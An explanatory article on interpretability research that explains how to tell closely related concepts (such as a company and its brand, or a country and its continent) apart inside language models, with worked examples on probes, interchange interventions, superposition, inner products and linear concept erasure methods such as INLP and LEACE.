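# Telling Closely Related Concepts Apart Inside Language Models

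## What would it mean for a model to hold two linked concepts separately?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make its prediction, it computes thousands of numbers for every word, and those numbers represent, in some form, what the text is about, such as its language, the people in it, or the country a city lies in. Interpretability researchers try to work out which numbers represent which concept. Much of the difficulty comes from linked concepts, which usually occur together or imply one another. For example, a sentence about Paris involves France, the French language and Central European Time. Telling such concepts apart inside a model means finding a part of its computation that represents one of them and not the others.

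Suppose a researcher looks at a model's internal numbers and finds a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of them, that is strongly active on the word "Nike" and close to zero in texts about banks or the weather. The label "Nike" would be ambiguous. The direction might stand for the company, with its headquarters in Oregon and its share price, or for the brand, which is the name, the swoosh and the slogan. It might also stand for Phil Knight, who co-founded the company, or for sportswear in general. A few texts about Adidas would quickly test the sportswear reading. The other three are harder to tell apart because people who write about one of them tend to mention the others. Similar cases occur in real experiments. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, asked a model for the founder of the company that makes a given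 product.

### From activations to features

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That vector is an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer share a residual stream: one running vector per token position, which every layer takes as input and adds its own output to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

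h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the stream entering layer ℓ. Attn is attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention's output is added. MLP is a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Halfway through the model, the vector at "Nike" is a sum of many contributions, such as the word itself, its grammatical role, and any facts the earlier layers have retrieved. If the model represents the company, brand and founder at all at this position, they are in the same list of numbers.

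It would be convenient if each number in the list, each neuron, stood for one concept. Mostly that isn't so. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts each drive it to a large value and changing it affects behaviour connected with both. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the hypothesis that an activation is a sum

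f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

in which each a is a fixed direction belonging to one concept and each z measures how strongly that concept is present in the text x. If that picture is right, a model can keep the company and the brand in one vector and still keep them separate, as a point in a room has a single position but a height and a distance from the wall that can vary independently.

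A feature is a part of an activation (one number, a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions) that someone proposes as the carrier of a concept. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that machine learning researchers use the word for both the carrier and the concept it carries; here it means only the carrier. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the concept and have a causal effect on it. The looser definition is more useful for comparing methods, since a method can propose a feature that turns out to be the wrong one.

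Barez and colleagues describe concepts as distinct, reusable units of information that one can recognise across contexts, and they add that a concept need not have a human name. So the model may have a single unit covering both Nike the company and everything that carries its name, where an analyst expects two.

Researchers find features mostly with two tools, featurizers and probes. A featurizer is a mapping from raw activations to features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a mapping that brings dimensions and concepts closer to a one-to-one match. A featurizer may be a rotation of the space or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. To build one for "this text concerns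 Nike as a company", a researcher labels some texts yes and others no, records the model's activations on them, fits weights that separate the two groups, and then checks the fit on texts held back from training.

### One interchange intervention, with Paris as base and Tokyo as source

An intervention, unlike a probe, changes an activation in the middle of a run and lets the remaining layers continue from the changed value. A researcher can set a feature to zero, push the activation along a direction, or copy in a value from a different run. Copying in a value is called an interchange intervention, and it requires two texts. The model gives its answer on the base input, and the source input supplies the new value. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark for separating the attributes of a single entity, illustrates this with two cities.

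1. Run the model on the base input "Paris is in the continent of". Left alone, it answers "Europe".
2. Run it on the source input "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at a chosen layer. The source need not mention continents.
3. Pass the Paris activation and the Tokyo activation through the featurizer, and pick out the feature F that supposedly carries the continent.
4. Run the base input again. At the chosen layer, give F its Tokyo value, keep everything else at its Paris value, and convert the result back into an ordinary activation.
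5. Let the later layers finish. If the answer is now "Asia", that is evidence that F carries the continent.
6. Do the same swap on a base input about something else, such as "People in Paris speak". "French" means that F left the language alone. "Japanese" means that the swap moved the language too.

When F is a subspace, the swap comes down to a line of algebra. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, define it as rotating both activations into new coordinates, replacing the coordinates that belong to the feature, and rotating back. For a single source that is the same as

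h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P is the projection onto the feature's subspace, an operation that keeps the part of a vector lying in the subspace and discards the rest. If P keeps everything, the whole vector comes from Tokyo. This is whole-state patching, and it will usually turn "Europe" into "Asia", but it brings the Japanese language and the Tokyo time zone with it. A smaller P has a chance of moving the continent alone.

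Copying the value for F from a run on a source text ensures that it is one the model produces. Huang and colleagues argue that most values a researcher might write in never arise on any real input.

The choice of texts also limits what a swap can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that such an experiment traces only the difference between its two inputs. In their example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" varies the landmark but keeps the language English, while pairing it with its Italian translation varies only the language. This works when the concepts to be separated can vary one at a time. Paris and Tokyo, however, differ in country, continent, language and time zone all at once, so no single pair of texts about the two cities will isolate any one of these properties, and the feature has to isolate it instead.

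### Four claims about the same direction

A researcher who says that a direction "represents" the Nike brand may be making any of four claims. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often treat them as the same claim.

The weakest claim is that the concept is readable, meaning that a probe can predict from the activation whether the text concerns the brand. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two ways an accurate probe can mislead. The information may be present without the model using it, or a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from surface patterns.

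To claim control over a concept is to claim that changing the activation changes how the concept appears in the text. For example, pushing the activation along the concept's direction makes the model write more about swooshes and slogans. Mueller and colleagues caution that being able to separate features cleanly with a classifier does not guarantee being able to control each one in isolation.

Isolation is the claim that the change affects nothing else, so the slogan changes but the headquarters stays in Oregon. In practice, researchers can only check this for the concepts they think to test. Isolation is also worthless without control, since a feature that affects nothing leaves every other concept intact. The literature sometimes combines the two. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, list three things that researchers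 have meant by a linear representation: a subspace in which pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ, a measurement that a probe can take, and an intervention that changes one concept without changing others, which requires both control and isolation.

The last criterion is use, meaning that the model itself relies on this part of the activation when nobody is intervening. Yetman gives a philosophical account of why this is a further requirement. On Yetman's view, a state of a system represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about which inks the printer had in stock. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so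 the map represents the streets and not the inks, even though a probe for ink would succeed.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features with the most weight in the probe were largely not the ones to which the model's own answers were most sensitive. Being able to steer a model with a direction also doesn't settle how the model itself uses that direction. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

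A probe score for the Nike direction is evidence of readability, and steering the model's text with that direction would be evidence of control. Questions about the company, the founder and the other linked concepts would test isolation. Showing use would require evidence about what the model does without intervention.

### How two concepts can be linked

Not all links are alike, and the kind of link affects how much separation one can reasonably ask for.

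Entailment is the strictest kind of link. A city's country fixes its continent, though not the other way round, as Huang and colleagues note of the attributes in their data. Suppose an intervention changes the country of Paris to Japan. A clean swap would leave the continent as Europe, but no city is in both Japan and Europe. A model that computes the continent from the country will change both, as it should, and will then fail a test of isolation even if the two concepts occupy different subspaces. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Country and continent are not causally separable.

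Country and language are correlated, but neither entails the other. People speak French in most cities in France, but also in Montreal, and Switzerland has several official languages. Huang and colleagues give time zone and country as another such pair, where one predicts the other well but doesn't determine it. Exceptions exist for pairs like these, and researchers can collect them.

Latitude and longitude are hard to separate for a different reason. They are the least correlated of the pairs that Huang and colleagues compare, but their values come from the same set of possible outputs. Cairo, for example, lies at about 30 degrees north and 31 degrees east. If an intervention makes a model produce a number near 30, we can't tell from the number alone which coordinate it belongs to, and a feature that only makes numbers in that range more likely would affect the answers to both questions.

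Other concepts refer to nearly the same thing, like a company and its brand. Unlike a country and its language, the two share a name. "Nike fell three percent" is about the company and "Nike is cool again" is about the brand, but many sentences could be about either. Nike also owns Converse, though, so a story about Converse can be about the company without being about the Nike brand.

### Why correlation makes reading and intervening ambiguous

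Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that a probe's accuracy alone cannot show whether it has learned one concept or a mix of two. Suppose a researcher wants to measure whether restaurant reviews praise the service, and that good service and good food tend to go together. One score gives a point for praise of the service and nothing for praise of the food. Another gives the same point for service and adds half a point for praise of the food. On either score, reviews that praise the service get at least one point and the rest get at most half a point, so both scores sort the reviews perfectly. But only the second score changes when praise of the food changes and praise of the service does not.

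Training makes the mixture likely because it rewards a probe for using any information that improves its predictions. Park and colleagues imagine a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men, so that a probe for French could also pick up maleness. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the same point about grammar. A probe for grammatical categories may rely mainly on which word is present and get the category right as a by-product. There may also be no single correct subspace for a probe to find. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used two methods to find the gender subspace in BERT, an older language model. The methods produced different subspaces, each of which preserved everything a classifier needed to read gender. They therefore also check whether the concept remains readable outside a subspace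 and whether other concepts are readable inside it.

Interventions have the same problem. Suppose a researcher swaps a candidate "brand" feature from an Adidas text into a Nike text, and the model then gives the Adidas slogan. This result fits both the brand label and the company label, because a model that now treats the subject as the Adidas company would also give the Adidas slogan. The only informative questions are those for which the labels predict different answers, such as where the headquarters is. Even if that answer changes, the feature may carry both concepts, or it may carry one from which later layers work out the other.

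Peng and colleagues observe that no method can disentangle two features that always occur together in the data. They give the example of someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. That person could use the single word "sidewalktree" until they saw a tree without a sidewalk. Mueller and colleagues qualify this slightly. They say that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which the concepts do not vary together are enough, in theory, to recover them independently.

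But the correlation could be in the researcher's examples or in the text the model was trained on. If it is only in the examples, better examples will fix it, and stories about Converse will help more than another thousand about running shoes. If it runs through the training text, the model may have learned a single merged concept, its own version of "sidewalktree", and no probe or intervention will find two. Huang and colleagues allow that two attributes of cities may not be fully separable in a given model, and evidence of that would itself be a finding about how the model organises what it has learned.

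## Why do representations of related concepts overlap?

Two concepts overlap in an activation when their directions are not perpendicular. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. A simple way to read a concept is to take the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. Overlap makes that reading ambiguous. If the company direction and the brand direction both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, a text about the brand alone still gives 60 percent of a full company reading. Pushing the activation towards the brand also raises the company reading, by 60 percent as much as the brand reading.

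The directions for two concepts may have a high cosine similarity because training placed them close together. This can happen because the model has limited space to represent concepts, because the two concepts occur together, or because one is a kind of the other. The cosine also depends on the coordinates in which a researcher measures the angle and on the texts used to compute the two directions.

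### Limited space and concepts that occur together

A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A language model's residual stream has a few thousand dimensions, but text involves far more concepts than that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition as an arrangement in which feature directions overlap but a decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy.

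Researchers study superposition in toy models, small networks that compress a long list of feature values into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the list. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the reconstruction of feature i as

f̂_i = ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

Here f_i is the true value of the feature, w_i is its direction, b_i is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum in the middle is the interference from every other feature present in the same input. Features whose directions are at right angles to w_i add nothing to this sum.

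A shortage of space alone explains little of the overlap. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The number of features active at once is a tighter constraint. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to recover every combination of k active features, the width must grow nearly with the square of k. Related concepts are usually active together, so they often interfere with each other.

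In toy models, training puts two features that always appear together at right angles if there are enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, it puts them side by side, where each at least pushes the other's reading in the correct direction. With fewer still, the network keeps only the average direction (a + b)/√2 and discards the difference (a − b)/√2, so it can represent both features or neither, but not one without the other. This merged feature corresponds to the "sidewalktree" of Peng and colleagues. Features that never appear together tend to point in opposite directions, because the ReLU removes negative interference.

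Prieto and colleagues repeated the exercise with real text in place of the artificial toy features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them occurred in each passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct about 1.6 million of these records. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" on the December side.

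Prieto and colleagues explain the overlap by arguing that interference between correlated features can help reconstruct them. Their network stored "Beatles" so weakly that it could reconstruct almost nothing from that word alone. Given whole passages, it accounted for more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, because related words contributed to the reconstruction. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles". In similar passages without the word, the network's negative constant and ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

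Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, also favours sharing dimensions. Giving each of d features its own strong direction requires squared weights that sum to about d, whereas projecting all of them onto m shared dimensions requires only m. In the Wikipedia experiment, the clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions, weakened with 800, and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

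If language models work in a similar way, the company and brand directions overlap because each concept is evidence for the other, and the overlap reduces errors on ordinary text. It causes errors mainly on unusual texts where one concept appears without the other.

Correlations also make the arrangement predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment in which ten small models per condition had to fit 30 classes into 10 dimensions. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the angles between classes had a correlation of only 0.17 from one training run to another. This rose to 0.26 when pairs of classes were correlated, and to 0.88 when correlations ran through the whole set. So the data largely determines which concepts become neighbours, and a model retrained on similar text would probably have similar overlaps.

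Some shared structure does not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the network arranged them as a map. Its accuracy was 98 percent with the whole representation, 93 percent with only the part that carried the coordinates, and 22 percent with that part removed. Nearby cities have similar representations in this network because the task requires their coordinates.

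### An angle depends on the choice of inner product

In the toy networks the decoder takes ordinary dot products between feature directions, so the angles have a direct effect on the output. That is not true of a language model's output layer. As Park and colleagues set it out, the model computes a vector λ(x) for the context x, holds a vector γ(y) for every possible next token y, and assigns probabilities by

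P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, each product λ(x) · γ(y) stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the angles between token directions can change. For example, if two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A leaves the first alone and sends the second to (0.6, 0.8), their cosine goes from 0 to 0.6. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions.

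Whether two vectors are orthogonal therefore depends on the choice of inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number and so fixes lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. Park and colleagues instead use a causal inner product, defined to give zero for any two causally separable concepts, such as language and gender.

To find it without listing every pair of concepts, they assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary shows no correlation between separable concepts. Drawing from the vocabulary matters, because running text can correlate separable concepts, as in the earlier example of French texts about men. The assumption leaves one free scale per dimension, and with the simplest choice of scales the inner product of two directions u and v is

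⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This amounts to whitening the space, which means stretching it until the token vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts. Concepts about verbs overlapped with one another, as did concepts about pairs of languages. Capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns and English doesn't.

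The choice of inner product also affects steering. The direction that reads a concept from the context generally differs from the direction that changes it, so a researcher who confuses them may accidentally change other concepts too. The two directions coincide under the causal inner product, but in ordinary coordinates the steering direction is the reading direction multiplied by Cov(γ)⁻¹. When Park and colleagues added the steering direction for gender, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", while the relative probability of "King" and "king" stayed the same.

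The definition does not require any particular angle between the representations of country and continent, because the two concepts are not causally separable. The derivation also covers only the model's final layer, while most attempts to separate linked concepts intervene in the middle layers.

### Categories and their members

When one concept is a kind of another, some overlap is part of the meaning. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory from contrasts such as male and female to single properties such as being an animal. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by "is a kind of", in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. In slides on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) give the central relation as

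ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

with right angles in the sense of the causal inner product. The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. If the two parts have equal length, mammal and animal have a cosine of 0.71. Mammal and bird, with refinements perpendicular to each other, have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "animal". No better method would remove this overlap without removing the information that a mammal is an animal. Moving along the difference between bird and mammal, however, changes the kind of animal and leaves "animal" alone.

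*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a serious objection to this evidence. Running the same code on random, meaningless categories produced the same right angles. They also appeared between joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions, and in an untrained set of token vectors.

Whitening can make a category's vector perpendicular to the difference between a member's vector and the category's, even when the words are unrelated. Suppose whitening has made three token vectors a, b and c perpendicular, each of length 1, and the category's vector is their average, p = (a + b + c)/3. Then p · a and p · p both equal 1/3, so p · (a − p) = 0 for any three words. A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular, but in 2,048 dimensions it can come close. The right angle is therefore weak evidence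 that the model has learned the hierarchy.

Word co-occurrence provides better evidence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. In their fit, each extra step between two words in the hierarchy multiplies their normalised co-occurrence rate by about 0.29. They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on this distance, and the hierarchy is a regular tree, the main axes of variation among word vectors will follow the tree from coarse to fine. An early axis separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

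Nava and Wyart checked the prediction on 15-word hierarchies, sampling up to 5,000 hierarchies for each root word. Vectors from both Gemma 2B and word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, matched the prediction much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. The Gemma result held with and without whitening, so the objection about whitening doesn't apply to it. The results also suggest that this geometry needs no special mechanism for hierarchy, since co-occurrence counts alone produce it. The test left out words with several meanings, such as "Nike".

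These measurements concern single words at the model's output. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied named entities, including cities, people and organisations, in the middle layers of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For each step in a hierarchy, such as city to country, they fitted a linear map from the entity's activation to its parent's and used the map to derive a direction for each parent. They tested these directions on parts of the hierarchy absent from training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

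In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions picked out the correct parent for 68 percent of locations and 93 percent of organisations. Subtracting the direction for the true parent and adding another made the new parent the more likely answer in 67 and 57 percent of cases. Directions made by averaging the activations of a parent's members did much worse, at 42 and 7 percent. The hierarchical information occupied roughly 150 to 250 of the models' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, in a different subspace for each domain. The readout could be wrong at one level and right at another. For Leping, a Chinese city, it gave India as the country but correctly gave Eastern Asia as the region. Sakata and colleagues scored whether the intended parent changed, but not whether a city's language or time zone changed too.

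A further test, in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), recovered the hierarchy of concepts from their attributes. It counted one concept as a kind of another if the first concept's vector projected strongly onto the second's attribute directions. Compared with WordNet, this rule had an F1 score of 77.1 out of 100 for animals in a LLaMA model and 75.6 for food in Gemma. F1 penalizes both missed and false relations. Related concepts seem to overlap partly because they share attributes, though the rule still makes many mistakes.

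### Overlap that comes from the measuring method

A researcher can also find overlap where the model has none. Suppose an activation is

x = A·a + B·b + noise

where A is +1 if the text concerns the company and −1 if it doesn't, B does the same for the brand, and a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1. The model in this example keeps the two concepts perfectly apart. Each label is balanced between +1 and −1, and the correlation between the labels is ρ = 0.8. Among 1,000 texts, then, 450 concern both, 450 concern neither, 50 concern only the company and 50 only the brand.

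A popular way to find the company direction is to subtract the mean activation of the texts without the concept from the mean of the texts with it. Of the 500 company texts, 450 also concern the brand and 50 don't, so their mean is a + 0.8b. The mean of the other 500 is −a − 0.8b. In general the difference is

2(a + ρb)

The estimated company direction has a cosine of ρ/√(1 + ρ²) with the true brand direction b, or about 0.62 at ρ = 0.8. Estimating the brand direction in the same way gives 2(ρa + b), and the cosine between the two estimates is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), or about 0.98. The researcher would conclude that the model hardly distinguishes company from brand, although the true directions are perpendicular.

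Fitting a linear probe by least squares reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The probe's direction is proportional to a + cb, where c = ρσ²/(σ² + 1 − ρ²) and σ² is the variance of the noise in each dimension. The value of c is 0.59 when σ² = 1 and 0.17 when σ² = 0.1. It rises with noise because using the brand as a clue to the company improves the probe's predictions more when the activations are noisier.

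Regressing the activation on both labels together solves the problem, because the regression compares company texts with other texts while holding the brand fixed. On average, its estimates equal a and b. However, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.8 here, so the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many texts to get the same precision as with uncorrelated labels. At ρ = 0.99 the factor is about 50. The regression also corrects only for labelled concepts. If texts about the company also tend to mention the founder, and the founder isn't labelled, the company estimate will still contain some of the founder's direction.

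Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated this kind of error in an image model. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain artifact, the outline of a microscope lens, so the model had no chance to learn to rely on it. They then examined the classifier with test sets in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12 percent of the total for all the concepts tested. Their own method, ICON, divides a layer's variance among all the labelled concepts jointly, and it assigned the artifact less than 1 percent in the last two layers.

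When two concepts share variance, ICON assigns it to the stronger one. This prevents false alarms, but ICON could understate the weaker concept where a model used both.

### When data can separate two concepts, and when they cannot

The regression also fails at ρ = 1, because every text has A = B. The activation is then A·(a + b) plus noise, so the data depend only on the sum a + b. Adding any vector v to a and subtracting it from b leaves the fit unchanged, so the two directions are not identifiable.

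Without labels, the problem arises even when concepts are far from perfectly correlated. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues consider a learner that sees only data, which two or more independent factors generate through an unknown function. They prove that, with no further restriction on the factors or the function, infinitely many other sets of factors mix all the original ones and would produce data with exactly the same distribution.

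If two independent factors z₁ and z₂ each follow the standard bell curve, then the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A different generating function can produce the same data from the mixtures, so it is impossible to tell from the data which pair is the real one.

The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled data alone. A method may still succeed under extra assumptions about how the factors combine or how often they are active, such as the sparsity that sparse autoencoders rely on. Shi and colleagues describe a variant of sparse autoencoders that is guaranteed to recover the true features under a specific model of how activations arise. They also describe an analysis in which the standard method finds the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Failures such as feature absorption, where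 one dictionary feature takes over part of what another should detect, can arise because more than one set of factors fits the data. Linked concepts are a harder case than the independent factors in the theorem, because a method that looks for independent factors starts from a false assumption about them.

Additional kinds of data can restore identifiability. In the company and brand example, a contrastive pair is two texts that differ in A but agree in B. Subtracting their activations gives 2a plus noise, whatever the correlation in the rest of the data. Intervening on the texts has a similar effect. If a researcher decides by coin toss whether each text concerns the company, independently of the brand, ρ becomes 0 and the simple difference of means is correct. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, unlabelled pairs can also suffice if the two members share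 some factors and the learner knows how many have changed.

The pairs must differ only in the intended concept, which is hard to achieve. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and place in a deck of cards. Averaging over many varied pairs reduces the effect of these unintended differences, because a pair like "man" and "woman" shares the gender difference with "king" and "queen" but not the other two.

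A pair of examples can isolate a change of country within a continent, but not the continent's direction. Being in a country entails being on its continent, so any pair that differs in continent also differs in country.

A company and its brand can each vary without the other, at least in principle. A researcher could compare texts that differ only in the company, then separately compare texts that differ only in the brand. If both comparisons gave the same direction, the overlap would be in the model, and no choice of inner product could remove it, because parallel directions remain parallel under every invertible linear change of coordinates.

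## Can one concept be erased without damaging a related one?

A researcher can remove a concept from the activations, rather than swap its value, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as a test of what information a model uses. If a model relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed. If they don't, the model probably wasn't relying on it.

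The test is valid only if the erasure removes the intended concept and leaves the rest intact. For example, we can learn about the company by erasing it from an activation at "Nike" only if the brand remains. The concept must also have a value that means "absent". *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses erasure for medical symptoms, which a patient may not have, but not for gender or occupation. A city's country also has no "absent" value, because every city is in a country.

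### Methods of linear erasure

The best-known methods aim to stop linear classifiers from detecting the concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early one, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a yes/no concept, it works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation, by multiplying with P = I − wwᵀ/|w|².
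3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

The eraser is the product of all these projections. One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry information about the concept. But each round also removes dimensions that may carry other information. To erase 41 types of grammatical relation from BERT, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of its 768 dimensions.

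Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fix the number of dimensions in advance and train the classifier and the eraser against each other:

min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀP xₙ)

Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ its concept label, θ the classifier's weights and ℓ its loss. P is a projection that removes k dimensions. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that restricting P to projections makes the problem non-convex, so the usual guarantees of optimisation don't apply. The method therefore relaxes the restriction, allowing P to be any weighted average of such projections. It alternates gradient steps on θ and P, then converts the final P to a true projection. Huang and colleagues later included this method in the RAVEL benchmark as the relaxed linear adversarial probe.

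Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs no such training. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the activations have the same mean for every value of the concept. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations x and the concept labels z. A matrix P achieves it if and only if

P Cov(x, z) = 0

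Many matrices satisfy this condition. LEACE is the solution that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[x])

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ its pseudoinverse, and Π the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(x, z). LEACE centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part correlated with the concept, reverses the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original. Erasing a yes/no concept removes one dimension. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still identify the part of speech slightly better than by guessing.

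An ordinary projection that removes the difference between the two class means also satisfies the condition. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the rest of the space less. Mean projection generally changes the activations more than LEACE does. According to *MidSteer* (2026), erasing a concept by subtracting its steering direction is the same as LEACE only if the activations have mean zero and are already whitened.

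LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and, strictly, only the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) erased attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. It scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, which is chance, on the fitting data, but small neural networks still scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on new images. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they may be able to use a concept that LEACE has erased.

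### What erasing the company does to the brand

Suppose the company direction is a = (1, 0) and the brand direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. A text about the brand alone has the activation (0.6, 0.8), and its brand reading, the dot product with b, is 1. Projecting out the company direction leaves (0, 0.8), and the brand reading falls to 0.64. In general, the projection removes a share of the brand reading equal to the squared cosine, so it would remove the whole reading if the two directions coincided.

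Correlation causes damage even when the model keeps the concepts perpendicular. Take the earlier example of 1,000 texts, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and a correlation of 0.8 between the labels A and B, and ignore the noise. The covariance of the activations with the company label is then

Cov(x, A) = a + 0.8b = (1, 0.8)

Any linear eraser that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the company must map this vector to zero. In two dimensions, the only number left is B − 0.8A, up to scale.

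| The text concerns | Number of texts | Activation before | B − 0.8A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and brand | 450 | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| Neither | 450 | (−1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Company only | 50 | (1, −1) | −1.8 |
| Brand only | 50 | (−1, 1) | 1.8 |

The average is now 0 both for texts about the company and for the rest, as the guarantee requires. But the average for brand texts has dropped from 1 to 0.36, or 1 − ρ². The sign still correctly shows whether a text is about the brand, though 900 of the texts are now at 0.2 or −0.2, where a little noise would mix them up.

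Information about the company hasn't disappeared either. Among the brand texts, a value of 0.2 means the text also concerns the company, and 1.8 means it doesn't. A non-linear classifier could recover the company label for all 1,000 texts from this one number.

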